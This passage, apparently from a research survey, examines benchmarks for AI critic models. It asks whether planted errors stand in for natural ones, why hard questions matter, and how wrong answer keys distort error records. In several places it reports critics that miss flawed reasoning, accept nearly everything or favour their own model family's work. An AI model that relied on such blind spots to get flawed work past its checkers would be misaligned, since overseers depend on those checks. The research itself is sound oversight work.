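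About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. If only those count as catches, the miss rate for all twelve critics together rises from 4.3% to 9.8%. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. Both judges rated explanations from their own model family more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points in Sonnet's case.

Verdicts alone can mislead. The specification for one module required every change to happen on a clock tick, but the module reset itself as soon as the reset signal arrived. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged the module only because they objected to a construct that is legal in SystemVerilog, the newer version of the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the construct and passed the module. None of the three noticed the reset defect, but only Gemini lost a mark, for its single miss in the 114 pairs.

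The audit covered the 114 pairs but not the mutants, so it can't show whether the gap between real and planted bugs would grow if critics had to explain the bugs correctly.

### Does the better critic win on both kinds of error?

A buyer choosing between two critics only needs to know which is better. Planted errors might be enough to show that, even if they give the wrong miss rate for each.

*OptArgus* offers some support. It compares two detectors that look for mistakes in a model's translation of a business problem into mathematics and code. Both are built on the same language model, but one checks everything in a single pass, while the other divides the work among agents that specialize in different kinds of error.

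On 1,266 cases with one planted error each, the first error the single-pass detector reported was in the right broad category 72.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the specialists. On the 6,292 natural cases, the single-pass detector had an F1 of 52.1% for detecting whether a case contained any error, compared with 61.7% for the specialists. The specialists correctly reported no errors on 85.3% of the clean cases, compared with 48.3% for the single-pass detector.

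The same detector therefore did better on both kinds of error, but with only two detectors, the rankings would agree half the time by chance. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a different underlying model, the specialists did better again, though they were only slightly better at naming the exact type of planted error.

The twelve critics in *RTLReviewBench* also rank similarly on real bugs and mutants. But most of their mistakes were false alarms, and both tests used the same correct modules, so a ranking by accuracy would look stable even if the critics' ability to find bugs differed a lot between the tests.

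*OptArgus* cannot show whether natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, because it scores them differently. For planted errors, it measures whether the detector's first complaint identifies the one known error, while for natural errors it measures whether the detector can tell flawed work from sound work. A detector could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

It does show how much the mix of planted errors can differ from the mix of natural ones. It lists 18 types of error in the objective (what the business wants to maximize or minimize) and 18 in the variables (the quantities it can choose), so a test that planted every type equally often would have as many objective errors as variable errors. In the natural cases, experts found objective errors in 92 and variable errors in 1,126, about twelve times as many.

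These labels took a lot of work, because the researchers could not find the errors by checking final answers alone. For some generators, up to 31.1% of the cases that reached the correct optimal value still contained a mistake in the mathematics or code. A missing constraint, for instance, may leave the answer unchanged with one set of numbers but change it greatly with another.

Belikova and Rykov argue from their survey of benchmarks that each way of collecting errors produces a different mix of errors. One semi-natural benchmark withholds the information needed to answer a question, so models make up an answer. Another selects real user requests that are likely to cause failures. Both overrepresent the errors their designs encourage. Belikova and Rykov also warn that good performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. They base this warning on how the benchmarks are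 built, since they did not run the same detectors on synthetic, semi-natural and natural errors.

The paper's only experiment tested scoring methods. It used 154 model answers in which several people had marked the false passages, and scored each person's marks as if they were a detector's output. It compared these marks first with the text that most of the other people had marked, then with all the text that any of the others had marked. Between the first comparison and the second, the score fell from 0.288 to 0.071 on a metric that requires identical boundaries, and rose from 0.410 to 0.750 on one that accepts any mark inside the reference passage.

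A planted error has exact boundaries, but people marking a real error may disagree about where it begins and ends. A detector could therefore score differently on a benchmark of real errors than on one of planted errors, even if both kinds were equally easy for it to detect.

### What happens when critics learn from planted errors

If planted errors were a good substitute for real ones, a critic trained on planted errors should also learn to catch real ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, using table-reading mistakes such as quoting a value from the wrong column or leaving out a relevant row.

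The researchers trained two critics from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One learned from answers by a larger model, Qwen3-8B, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had identified the errors. The other learned from errors that the researchers inserted with simple rules. The test used 3,600 passages that three generators wrote in answer to three sets of questions about tables. Half of the passages contained a real error.

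The critic trained on real errors reached an average F1 of 78.2%, against 69.5% for the untrained model. A critic that flagged every passage would score 66.7%, only slightly below the untrained model. The critic trained on planted errors beat the untrained model when the generator or the questions were the same as in its training data. It did worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on answers by Llama 4 Scout, a different kind of generator. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had learned the peculiarities of the planted errors.

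The comparison somewhat favours real errors, because Sonnet 3.7 also labelled the test passages, though this time it was given the correct answers. A manual check found 92.7% of these labels correct. Some of the advantage of the critic trained on real errors may therefore come from learning to agree with Sonnet, including when Sonnet was wrong. This doesn't explain why, in some settings, training on planted errors made the other critic worse than no training.

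The rules may have been too simple, and planted errors might work if they looked more like real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested almost exactly this idea. As described earlier, its program for planting errors in multiplications could reproduce nearly every mistake the models made on their own.

The researchers trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. To test the models, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue.

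The models learned to recognize planted errors but often failed to recognize natural ones, which came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognized 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones.

The drop for gemma-3 is the smaller of the two but more informative, because the planted errors in multiplication reproduced 99% of the model's natural mistakes. The researchers didn't measure this for Sudoku, where the program that planted errors may have left out some kinds of mistake. Not every drop in multiplication was as large as gemma-3's. Qwen2.5 recognized 100% of planted errors and 78% of its natural ones.

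The researchers attribute the failure to the context in which the errors occur. A program that changes digits at random may produce the same wrong number as the model, but usually at a step the model would have got right. When the model checks that step, it can calculate the correct answer and find the error. Natural errors occur at steps where the model tends to go wrong, so it may go wrong again when it checks them. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the original mistake.

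A benchmark with the right mix of error types can still give the wrong miss rate if its planted errors are in places where the critic would not have made them.

The experiment tested very small models correcting their own work, and a critic that differs from the generator might not share its weak spots. The problem is probably worst when the two are closely related, as when a company has one copy of a model check another copy's work. The researchers also did not count how often their models reported a mistake where there was none, so the recognition rates don't show how well the models told errors from correct steps.

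### Planted errors that gave similar scores

The best evidence in favour of planting comes from data cleaning, which uses software to find wrong entries in databases. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of planting errors in a table of films. An older program that follows fixed rules might change "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" or a running time of "142 min" to "142 mix". The paper's own system, TableEG, might replace the title with "The Truman Show" or the running time with "521 min".

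Liu and colleagues trained a language model, TableEG, to generate errors, using 12 real datasets in which the wrong entries were already labelled. They report that detection programs scored about as well on TableEG's errors as on real ones, across nearly all the datasets and programs they tried. The scores were closest for programs based on machine learning. TableEG's errors also resembled real ones more closely than errors from a rule-based program or from GPT-3.5 without special training.

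This shows that planted errors can stand in for real ones, at least for some purposes. But TableEG had to be trained on a collection of real, labelled errors, and researchers lack such a collection for a new reasoning model. Database errors, which come from typing mistakes, faulty scans and badly merged records, also have little in common with a flawed step in a proof. A method like this might be more useful for turning a few hundred expert-labelled errors into many thousands than for replacing the experts.

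Asking a language model to make realistic mistakes seems to work less well. Liu and colleagues found that without training on real errors, models mostly made superficial changes. In early trials for the multiplication and Sudoku study, models often announced that they were making a mistake or made one that looked unnatural. Both studies used models that are now old, and a current model may well do better.

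### Selection can matter more than origin

Planted errors can be harder than real ones. In OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, people found the planted bugs harder, perhaps because of how OpenAI had collected each set. In *RTLReviewBench*, the selection made the real bugs harder. A program made the planted bugs without any attempt to hide them, while a simulator identified the real bugs whether or not a reader would have noticed them.

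*RTLReviewBench* also shows how strongly selection can affect scores. The critics' average accuracy was 86.2% on the 42 designs with real bugs and 88.8% on the same designs with mutants, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. On a hard subset, made up of the 22 pairs in which at least half of the critics had misjudged one of the modules, average accuracy was 67%, compared with 86% on all 114 pairs. This drop is partly circular, since the same critics' mistakes determined the subset. Even so, keeping only errors that current critics miss can easily change a benchmark's scores by more than the switch from real to planted errors did here.

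A fair comparison would therefore have to select both kinds of error in the same way. Researchers could give a generator a set of questions, use tests or an answer key to find its failures, and plant errors in its correct answers to other questions of the same kind. Any rule for dropping easy cases would have to apply to both sets. The number of different questions would matter more than the number of critics, since twelve critics judging the same 42 designs are still tested on only 42 real bugs.

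Until such comparisons exist for other subjects, there is no general factor for converting a miss rate on planted errors into one on real errors. The critics' threefold difference on Verilog modules applies only to one family of generators and one crude way of planting bugs, so it should not be used to correct the miss rates that Litvak measured on psychology papers, where the planted errors were deliberately harder.

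## Why do the questions have to be difficult?

Researchers can collect natural errors only from questions that models get wrong, and strong models rarely get easy questions wrong. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench in 2024, they tried to balance solutions with right and wrong final answers. Even so, only 2 of the 207 flawed solutions to grade-school problems came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a strong open model at the time. The same model produced 88 of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

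Another reason to use difficult questions is that a critic that can solve a question may not need to follow the answer's reasoning. In the example about multiples of 4 and 6, it could work out that the answer is 33, see that the generator wrote 37, and call the answer flawed. The reference answers in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study gave critics a similar way to check answers. This is a good method when it works, but supervisors most need help with problems that the critic can't reliably solve, and a benchmark of easy questions would overstate how much help to expect.

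The questions should also resemble the work that needs overseeing. People need little help checking a model's school arithmetic, and a critic's miss rate on arithmetic is a poor guide to its miss rate on a long proof.

A question can meet one of these needs without meeting the others, because difficulty depends on the model attempting it. A problem that GPT-5 got wrong in 2025 may be easy for a critic released a year later. GPT-5's error is still real, but the newer critic can find it by solving the problem itself.

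### Hard questions and hidden errors

Answers to difficult questions can still contain errors that are easy to see. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of panels of AI critics, gives an example from an olympiad problem about sequences of whole numbers. The solution includes the false claim that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0, apart from r = 1, has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the left side is r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is also a root. Few people could solve the whole problem, but anyone who remembers school algebra can refute this step by trying k = 2.

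Other errors are much easier to overlook. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model acting as critic, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. To catch such an error, a critic has to notice that part of the argument is missing, which is harder than checking the written steps.

The two kinds of difficulty therefore need separate measurements. A generator's failure rate on a question measures how hard the question is, and the share of critics or readers who miss an error measures how hard that error is to spot.

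Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tried to select for both. Their benchmark includes 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, with expert labels. Before the experts saw the proofs, a model judged each one several times. If it called a proof correct in a share p of its verdicts, its uncertainty is the entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

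The measure of disagreement is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which the model's verdicts varied and dropped those that were trivial for it to judge.

Such a filter removes obvious errors, but it can also remove the best-hidden ones. If a flawed proof fools the model every time, then p = 1 and H = 0, so the proof looks like an easy case. Proofs like this exist. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a panel of critics, all versions of a model called Nemotron, that accepted 25 olympiad proofs. An independent jury gave 23 of them full marks. The critics had given each of the other two full marks in all 24 judgements, eight from each of three versions of the model.

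### ProcessBench and the effect of harder problems

The models in ProcessBench are now old, but it still shows what happens as problems get harder while the rules stay the same. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (mostly competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are harder still. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions.

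One of the critics below, Skywork-PRM-7B, is a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. The others are general language models instructed to act as critics. The scores are balanced F1 for identifying the first faulty step.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
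| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Solutions with a flawed step, among those with a correct final answer | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Average steps in a flawed solution | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

All four critics did worse on olympiad problems than on school problems, though the score of o1-mini, the only reasoning model among them, fell much less. Some of the drop has little to do with the mathematics. Flawed solutions to harder problems have more steps, so a critic has more ways to pick the wrong one. The experts also disagreed more often about where the first error was in these solutions, which suggests some of the labels are less certain.

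The row on correct final answers matters more for oversight. On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a flawed step. A generator might find a pattern in a few small cases and state it as a general result without proving it. Zheng and colleagues found the same trend for every generator, so a few error-prone models can't explain it.

Harder questions better test whether a critic can follow the reasoning, because solving the problem and comparing final answers catches a smaller share of the flawed solutions, even if the critic can solve every problem. Such a critic would miss any flawed solution that reaches the correct answer. It would miss 7 of the 207 flawed solutions (3%) on GSM8K and 259 of 759 (34%) on Omni-MATH.

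### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 and published it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026. They took 80 problems from recent contests, almost half of them from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code. The researchers then removed badly formatted solutions, which left 200.

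Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours judging all 1,860 steps, marking 1,080 correct and 780 flawed. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 answers were correct in every step. The critics' published scores imply that 42 of all 200 answers were fully correct, so three of the best models of the time gave 158 flawed answers to 80 questions. Getting that many flawed answers from school problems would have taken far more questions.

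About 78% of the answers are to open-ended questions, which mostly ask for a proof. For these, a critic can't rely on comparing short final answers, even if it has seen the problem before.

GPT-5 was the best critic. It accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 85.8%. Its score for naming the first faulty step was 69.7% when the researchers asked for that step directly, and 75.7% when they had it judge every step and took the first one it rejected. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained even more from judging every step, but several weaker critics did worse that way.

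Models that had done well on ProcessBench did very badly here at naming the first faulty step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model, fell from 78.3% to 37.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0% to 2.5%. Llama accepted 41 of the 42 correct answers but named the right step in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones.

Most weak critics failed by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for instance, accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the flawed ones.

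#### Whose errors are easiest to catch?

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators judge their own and one another's answers. All three caught errors most easily in answers by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. This supports the worry that a benchmark built from a weak model's errors will make critics look better than they are.

Some of the difference may come from the marking rule, which also counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error. A critic that spots one early mistake can therefore get credit for rejecting every step that follows from it. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest share of flawed steps, so critics may have received more of this credit when checking its work.

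Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the fewest errors in Gemini's answers, so those errors may have been harder to see, and Gemini may not have a blind spot for its own mistakes. There is better evidence that Gemini favoured its own work when it was right, since it passed 92.9% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's.

#### Is it easier to check a solution than to write one?

If checking is easier than solving, a critic could oversee a generator that is better at mathematics than the critic is. To test this, Pandit and colleagues compared two rates for each answer. The solve rate was the share of steps the generator got right, and the verification rate was the share on which the same model, acting as critic, agreed with the experts. The verification rate was higher on nearly every problem, which they took as a reason for optimism.

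However, a critic can beat the solve rate very easily. Suppose that 6 of an answer's 10 steps are correct, so the solve rate is 60%. A critic that marks every step as correct agrees with the experts on those 6 steps, so its verification rate is also 60%. A critic that correctly flags more steps than it wrongly flags will score higher than the solve rate. Claude Sonnet 4 would do so on most answers despite missing more than half of all flawed steps.

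*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) also argues that a critic doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Across eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, but each model's verdicts as a critic agreed with GPT-5.4's 88–96% of the time. GPT-5.4 was used in place of human experts, so a critic would not have been penalized for missing an error that GPT-5.4 also missed. If flawed answers are rare, a critic can also have a high agreement rate while missing a large share of them.

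Kong and colleagues found that models that were better at writing proofs also caught more flawed ones, but some of them rejected many valid proofs too. The study compared 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models' ranking as provers had a correlation of 0.78 with their ranking by the share of flawed proofs caught, but only 0.21 with their ranking by balanced F1, which also penalizes rejecting valid proofs. GPT-5.5, the best prover, accepted only 53% of the valid proofs.

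Even a strong prover can miss errors that it seldom makes. GPT-5.5 misread the problem or started in the wrong direction in 44% of its failed proofs, the most common cause of failure, while faulty reasoning accounted for 28%. When it acted as a critic, 66% of the flawed proofs it wrongly passed contained faulty reasoning. The two figures for faulty reasoning aren't strictly comparable, because the proofs it judged probably contained a different mix of errors from its own. But they suggest that the errors a model makes in its own proofs are a poor predictor of the errors it will miss in others' proofs.

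### Why harder questions don't explain the whole fall

Hard2Verify's problems are harder on average than those in ProcessBench, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. Llama's 58.0% on ProcessBench is an average that includes 82.9% on grade-school problems. On the Omni-MATH problems, which are olympiad level like Hard2Verify's, it scored 43.0%. That is still far above its 2.5% on Hard2Verify, and harder questions are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

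The answers in Hard2Verify came from three leading models of 2025, which were much stronger than the open models from 2024 that wrote the ProcessBench solutions. The critics' results on the three models suggest that the strength of the model that wrote the answers matters even when the problems come from the same set.

Hard2Verify also has far more open-ended questions than ProcessBench, 78.5% compared with about 10% by Pandit and colleagues' count. This may have hurt the performance of process reward models in particular. Researchers often train these models to estimate how likely a step is to lead to the correct final answer, and a proof has no short final answer.

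The marking in Hard2Verify was also stricter. A step is flawed if it uses a theorem without meeting the theorem's conditions, or wrongly claims that a second case is similar to the first. The difference is one of degree, because ProcessBench also counts missing justifications as errors. The rule that later steps inherit an earlier error can't explain the fall in scores, because it doesn't change which step is the first faulty one. The rule for proofs that leave out a case might contribute. The experts mark the last step of such a proof as flawed, so a critic that points to the place where the case should have appeared gets no credit.

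The test procedure also differed. Llama's ProcessBench score came from a majority vote over eight attempts, while its Hard2Verify score came from a single attempt. The process reward models' published rates are consistent with a test on 100 answers, 18 correct and 82 flawed, probably because the researchers had used the other 100 to choose each model's cut-off score. The small sample makes the 37.3% imprecise, but not nearly enough to explain a fall of 41 points.

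Instructions that suit one benchmark may not suit another. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) used a prompt optimized for ProcessBench that tells critics to be "as critical as possible". This prompt did not improve the performance of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on Hard2Verify.

To isolate the effect of question difficulty, researchers would need to give the same generators easier and harder problems of the same kind and mark all the answers by the same rules. They could also have the old ProcessBench generators attempt Hard2Verify's problems to see how much the generator matters.

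### Newer critics on Hard2Verify

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested several newer models on Hard2Verify with their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects and their severity instead of a verdict on every step. The table compares their results with those of Pandit and colleagues, using balanced F1 for single steps. Both GPT-5.4 scores come from Wang and colleagues.

| Critic | Original prompt | New prompt |
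|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 69.5 |

A change of prompt may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be a much worse critic than its predecessor. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored about nine points lower with the new prompt than in the original study, although both teams ran it at high reasoning effort. A critic that has to list defects can easily leave out a flawed step, which it couldn't do if it had to judge every step. Claude Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms with the new prompt but missed 37.5% of the flawed steps.

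GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, and a panel of five models that included GPT-5.4 reached only 84.4%. The remaining errors may be very hard to find, or some of the labels may be wrong or debatable, in which case no critic could score much higher. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

Weaker critics improved a lot when they had more chances to find errors. Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 61.5% to 74.6% by increasing its reasoning effort from low to high. Wang and colleagues had three copies of the same model review each answer independently and then discuss their findings, which raised the score to 82.3%. Majority voting did badly because the critics often flagged different steps. Pooling every step that any of them flagged worked much better, which suggests that a single reading often misses errors the same model could find on another attempt.

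### Where can hard questions still come from?

By autumn 2026, the best models had nearly saturated GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier of that mathematics benchmark. Their answers are easy to check, so both sets would once have been a convenient source of natural errors, but strong generators now make too few mistakes on them.

Errors take longer to find when they are rare. In Hard2Verify, experts spent at least 2.5 hours on each of 200 answers, and 158 of them (79%) were flawed. If only 10% had been flawed, the experts would have had to read 1,580 answers to find as many, which would have taken at least 3,950 hours.

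Researchers can reduce the experts' work by using an answer key. They can give a strong generator the same question many times and send experts only the attempts with wrong final answers. But this would exclude attempts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Such attempts were very common on Omni-MATH, and they are the ones where critics most need to follow the reasoning to catch the error.

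Old questions can also be made harder. *VeRA* (2026) turned 265 problems from the 1983 to 2001 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations into 1,321 harder variants. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 95.2% on the originals to 78.4% on the variants. These figures predate an audit that repaired or rejected some variants, so a few of the failures may be due to faulty questions. Newer models would presumably fail less often.

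Proofs are a better source for now. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems that Kong and colleagues collected and 48.9% on the doctoral-level ones. The automatic checker that marked these proofs rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs in a separate test on difficult cases, so GPT-5.5 may be better than its scores suggest. But it still makes plenty of mistakes, and critics miss many of them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the flawed proofs in the benchmark as correct, although these were probably harder than average because the benchmark was built from uncertain cases.

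Recent research offers harder problems that already have a known proof. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), models try to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science, and a cheaper model compares each attempt with the known proof because expert marking was too slow and expensive. A benchmark for critics would still need experts to label the errors, but they could use the automatic marks to help decide which proofs to read. They could also use a list of common failures, such as the one that *TCSAlgBench* (2026) gives its checker, which includes unsupported assumptions and constructions that the problem doesn't allow.

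A computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification, but models are getting very good at writing these proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved the correctness of 49 of the 50 programs with the longest reference proofs in one benchmark. The reference proofs had been public for months, so the model may have seen some of them.

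Writing specifications may be a better source of errors, because a program can meet its specification and still not do what the user wanted. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests models on real software issues, found that the models' work was accepted least often when they had to write specifications.

Finally, people sometimes find errors in AI-written research after its release, as with the OpenAI manuscripts that had to be withdrawn or repaired. A repaired proof is especially useful because it pairs an error that a model really made with a corrected version. Such cases are still scarce, and they include only the errors that somebody found.

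## How can anyone be sure that a recorded error is an error?

Sending experts only the answers that differ from the answer key saves them a lot of reading. But an answer can also differ from the key because the key is wrong, so this method collects the key's mistakes as well as the model's.

### Why better models make the problem worse

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. A model answers 90% of the questions correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the key's. Assume also that when both are wrong, they never give the same answer.

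On the 950 questions with a correct key, the model makes 95 mistakes. On the 50 with a wrong key, it answers 45 correctly and gives a different wrong answer to the other 5, so it disagrees with the key on all 50. Of the 145 total disagreements, the model's answer is correct in 45 (31%).

A model that is right 98% of the time disagrees with the key only 69 times, but in 49 of those cases (71%) the model is right. It makes far fewer mistakes than the first model, while the key has as many as before. In general, if the model's accuracy is a and the key's error rate is e, then:

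share of disagreements in which the model is right = e × a / (e × a + 1 − a)

| Key's error rate | Model 90% accurate | Model 95% accurate | Model 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 49% |
| 5% | 31% | 49% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | 66% | 83% |

Once the model's error rate falls a little below the answer key's, most of the recorded errors are correct answers. If these were left in the benchmark, a perfect critic would pass 49 of the 69 answers in the 98% case and appear to have a miss rate of 71%.

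If researchers kept only the questions that a model fails on every attempt, in order to collect its most consistent mistakes, they would probably increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A strong model will seldom fail a sound question five times in a row, but when the key is wrong, it will be marked wrong every time it answers correctly.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because questions that are hard for models are probably also hard for the people who write the keys. If so, a model would be right less often on the questions with wrong keys, and the shares in the table would be too high. The calculation also leaves out ambiguous questions, which may have no single right answer.

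### Eight misses on GPQA Diamond

According to Vellum, an AI software company, OpenAI reports a score of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 96.3% from independent tests. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a score of 96% means about 8 misses.

Recchia and colleagues had experts, most of them with PhDs, review the same 198 questions, and marked 7 as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers. GPT-6 Astra missed 8 of the 198. If those 8 include all 7 unreliable questions, and the model was right and the key wrong on each of the 7, then it made only one real mistake. But nobody has shown that the 7 are among the 8, and an expert's disagreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, so all 8 misses could be real mistakes.

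LabIndex, a site that catalogues benchmarks, reports that the research organization Epoch AI estimated that roughly 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which would limit scores to about 95%. GPT-6 Astra has already scored above that. Either fewer questions are invalid, or the model sometimes gives the official answer to an invalid question, which could happen if the question writer's mistake was predictable.

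An official answer can be right even when all the best models reject it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of many models' answers to look for suspicious questions, and six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed stood out. On questions like these, weak models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on the same unofficial answer. A wrong official answer would produce this pattern, but so would a wrong option that misled the stronger models, and GPQA's question writers tried to make the wrong options plausible. The researchers treated the official answers as correct because non-experts could not reliably tell which explanation was right.

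### What physicists found

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check answers that automatic graders had marked wrong. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks, and the graders rejected its answers to 250. On two of the benchmarks, HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and a question counted as rejected only if all of them failed.

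Physics PhD students then decided whether the fault lay with the question or its official answer, with the grader, or with the model:

| Benchmark | Answers marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

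Only 12 of the 250 apparent errors (5%) were clearly the model's. If a critic benchmark had accepted the graders' judgments without checking them, almost all of its error records would have been false.

Some faults are easy to confirm. One question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is an angle between two stars. The official answer was −√2, but neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer agreed and traced the official answer to an arithmetic slip at the end. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector but gives no distance or speed.

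The grading faults have a simpler cause. For the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol gave P / (3√6), and the answer key had √6 P / 18. These are equal, but PHYBench's grader gave the answer no credit because it compares the form of the two expressions. Better software can fix most of these cases, but finding a wrong key takes an expert.

The count of 12 is uncertain. Two reviewers independently classified 196 of the answers and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled the disagreements. In 22 of them, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't, so these disputes outnumbered the confirmed model errors. In the other 34, neither reviewer blamed the model. The reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them.

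The rules may also have hidden some real mistakes. If a question or its answer key was defective, the case counted as a benchmark error even if the model had also reasoned badly. Ansari and colleagues were checking final answers, so a wrong argument for a right answer would not have counted against the model. ProcessBench showed that such arguments can be common on hard problems.

The team also audited two research-level benchmarks, this time checking every question, whether or not the model had failed it. Specialists found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they checked in CritPt.

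Real errors remained after the corrections. On 45 questions across the six benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. One of these questions asks for the sum of three quantities. In all four attempts, the model correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. A critic benchmark needs errors like this one, which would have been hard to tell apart from the faulty questions without the audit.

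### Errors that people had written off

A strong model's last few failures on a benchmark may include real mistakes as well as errors in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 older benchmarks that many researchers considered saturated, meaning that models had improved as much as the labels allowed. They gave the questions to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong.

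On 14 of the benchmarks, the share of apparent failures that came from bad questions or labels ranged from 0% to 93%, and it was above half on eight of them. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, models appeared to make an average of 10.1 mistakes on the 300 questions checked. After the corrections, the average was 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures were real.

Some of these failures formed a pattern. One problem asks how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 4,422 / 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". When the researchers wrote more problems of this kind with prime numbers as answers, the model made the same mistake about 20% of the time. The models in the study are now old, but dismissing the remaining failures on a benchmark as label noise could still hide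 a systematic error like this one.

Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method finds only some of the bad questions. If every model's answer matches a wrong answer key, nobody looks at the question, and a critic benchmark would record the wrong answer as correct.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Benchmarks can contain errors even when experts write and review them. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but early human reviews found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people still had to check those flags.

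The corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out on 12 June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The first human reviews had apparently missed most of the errors.

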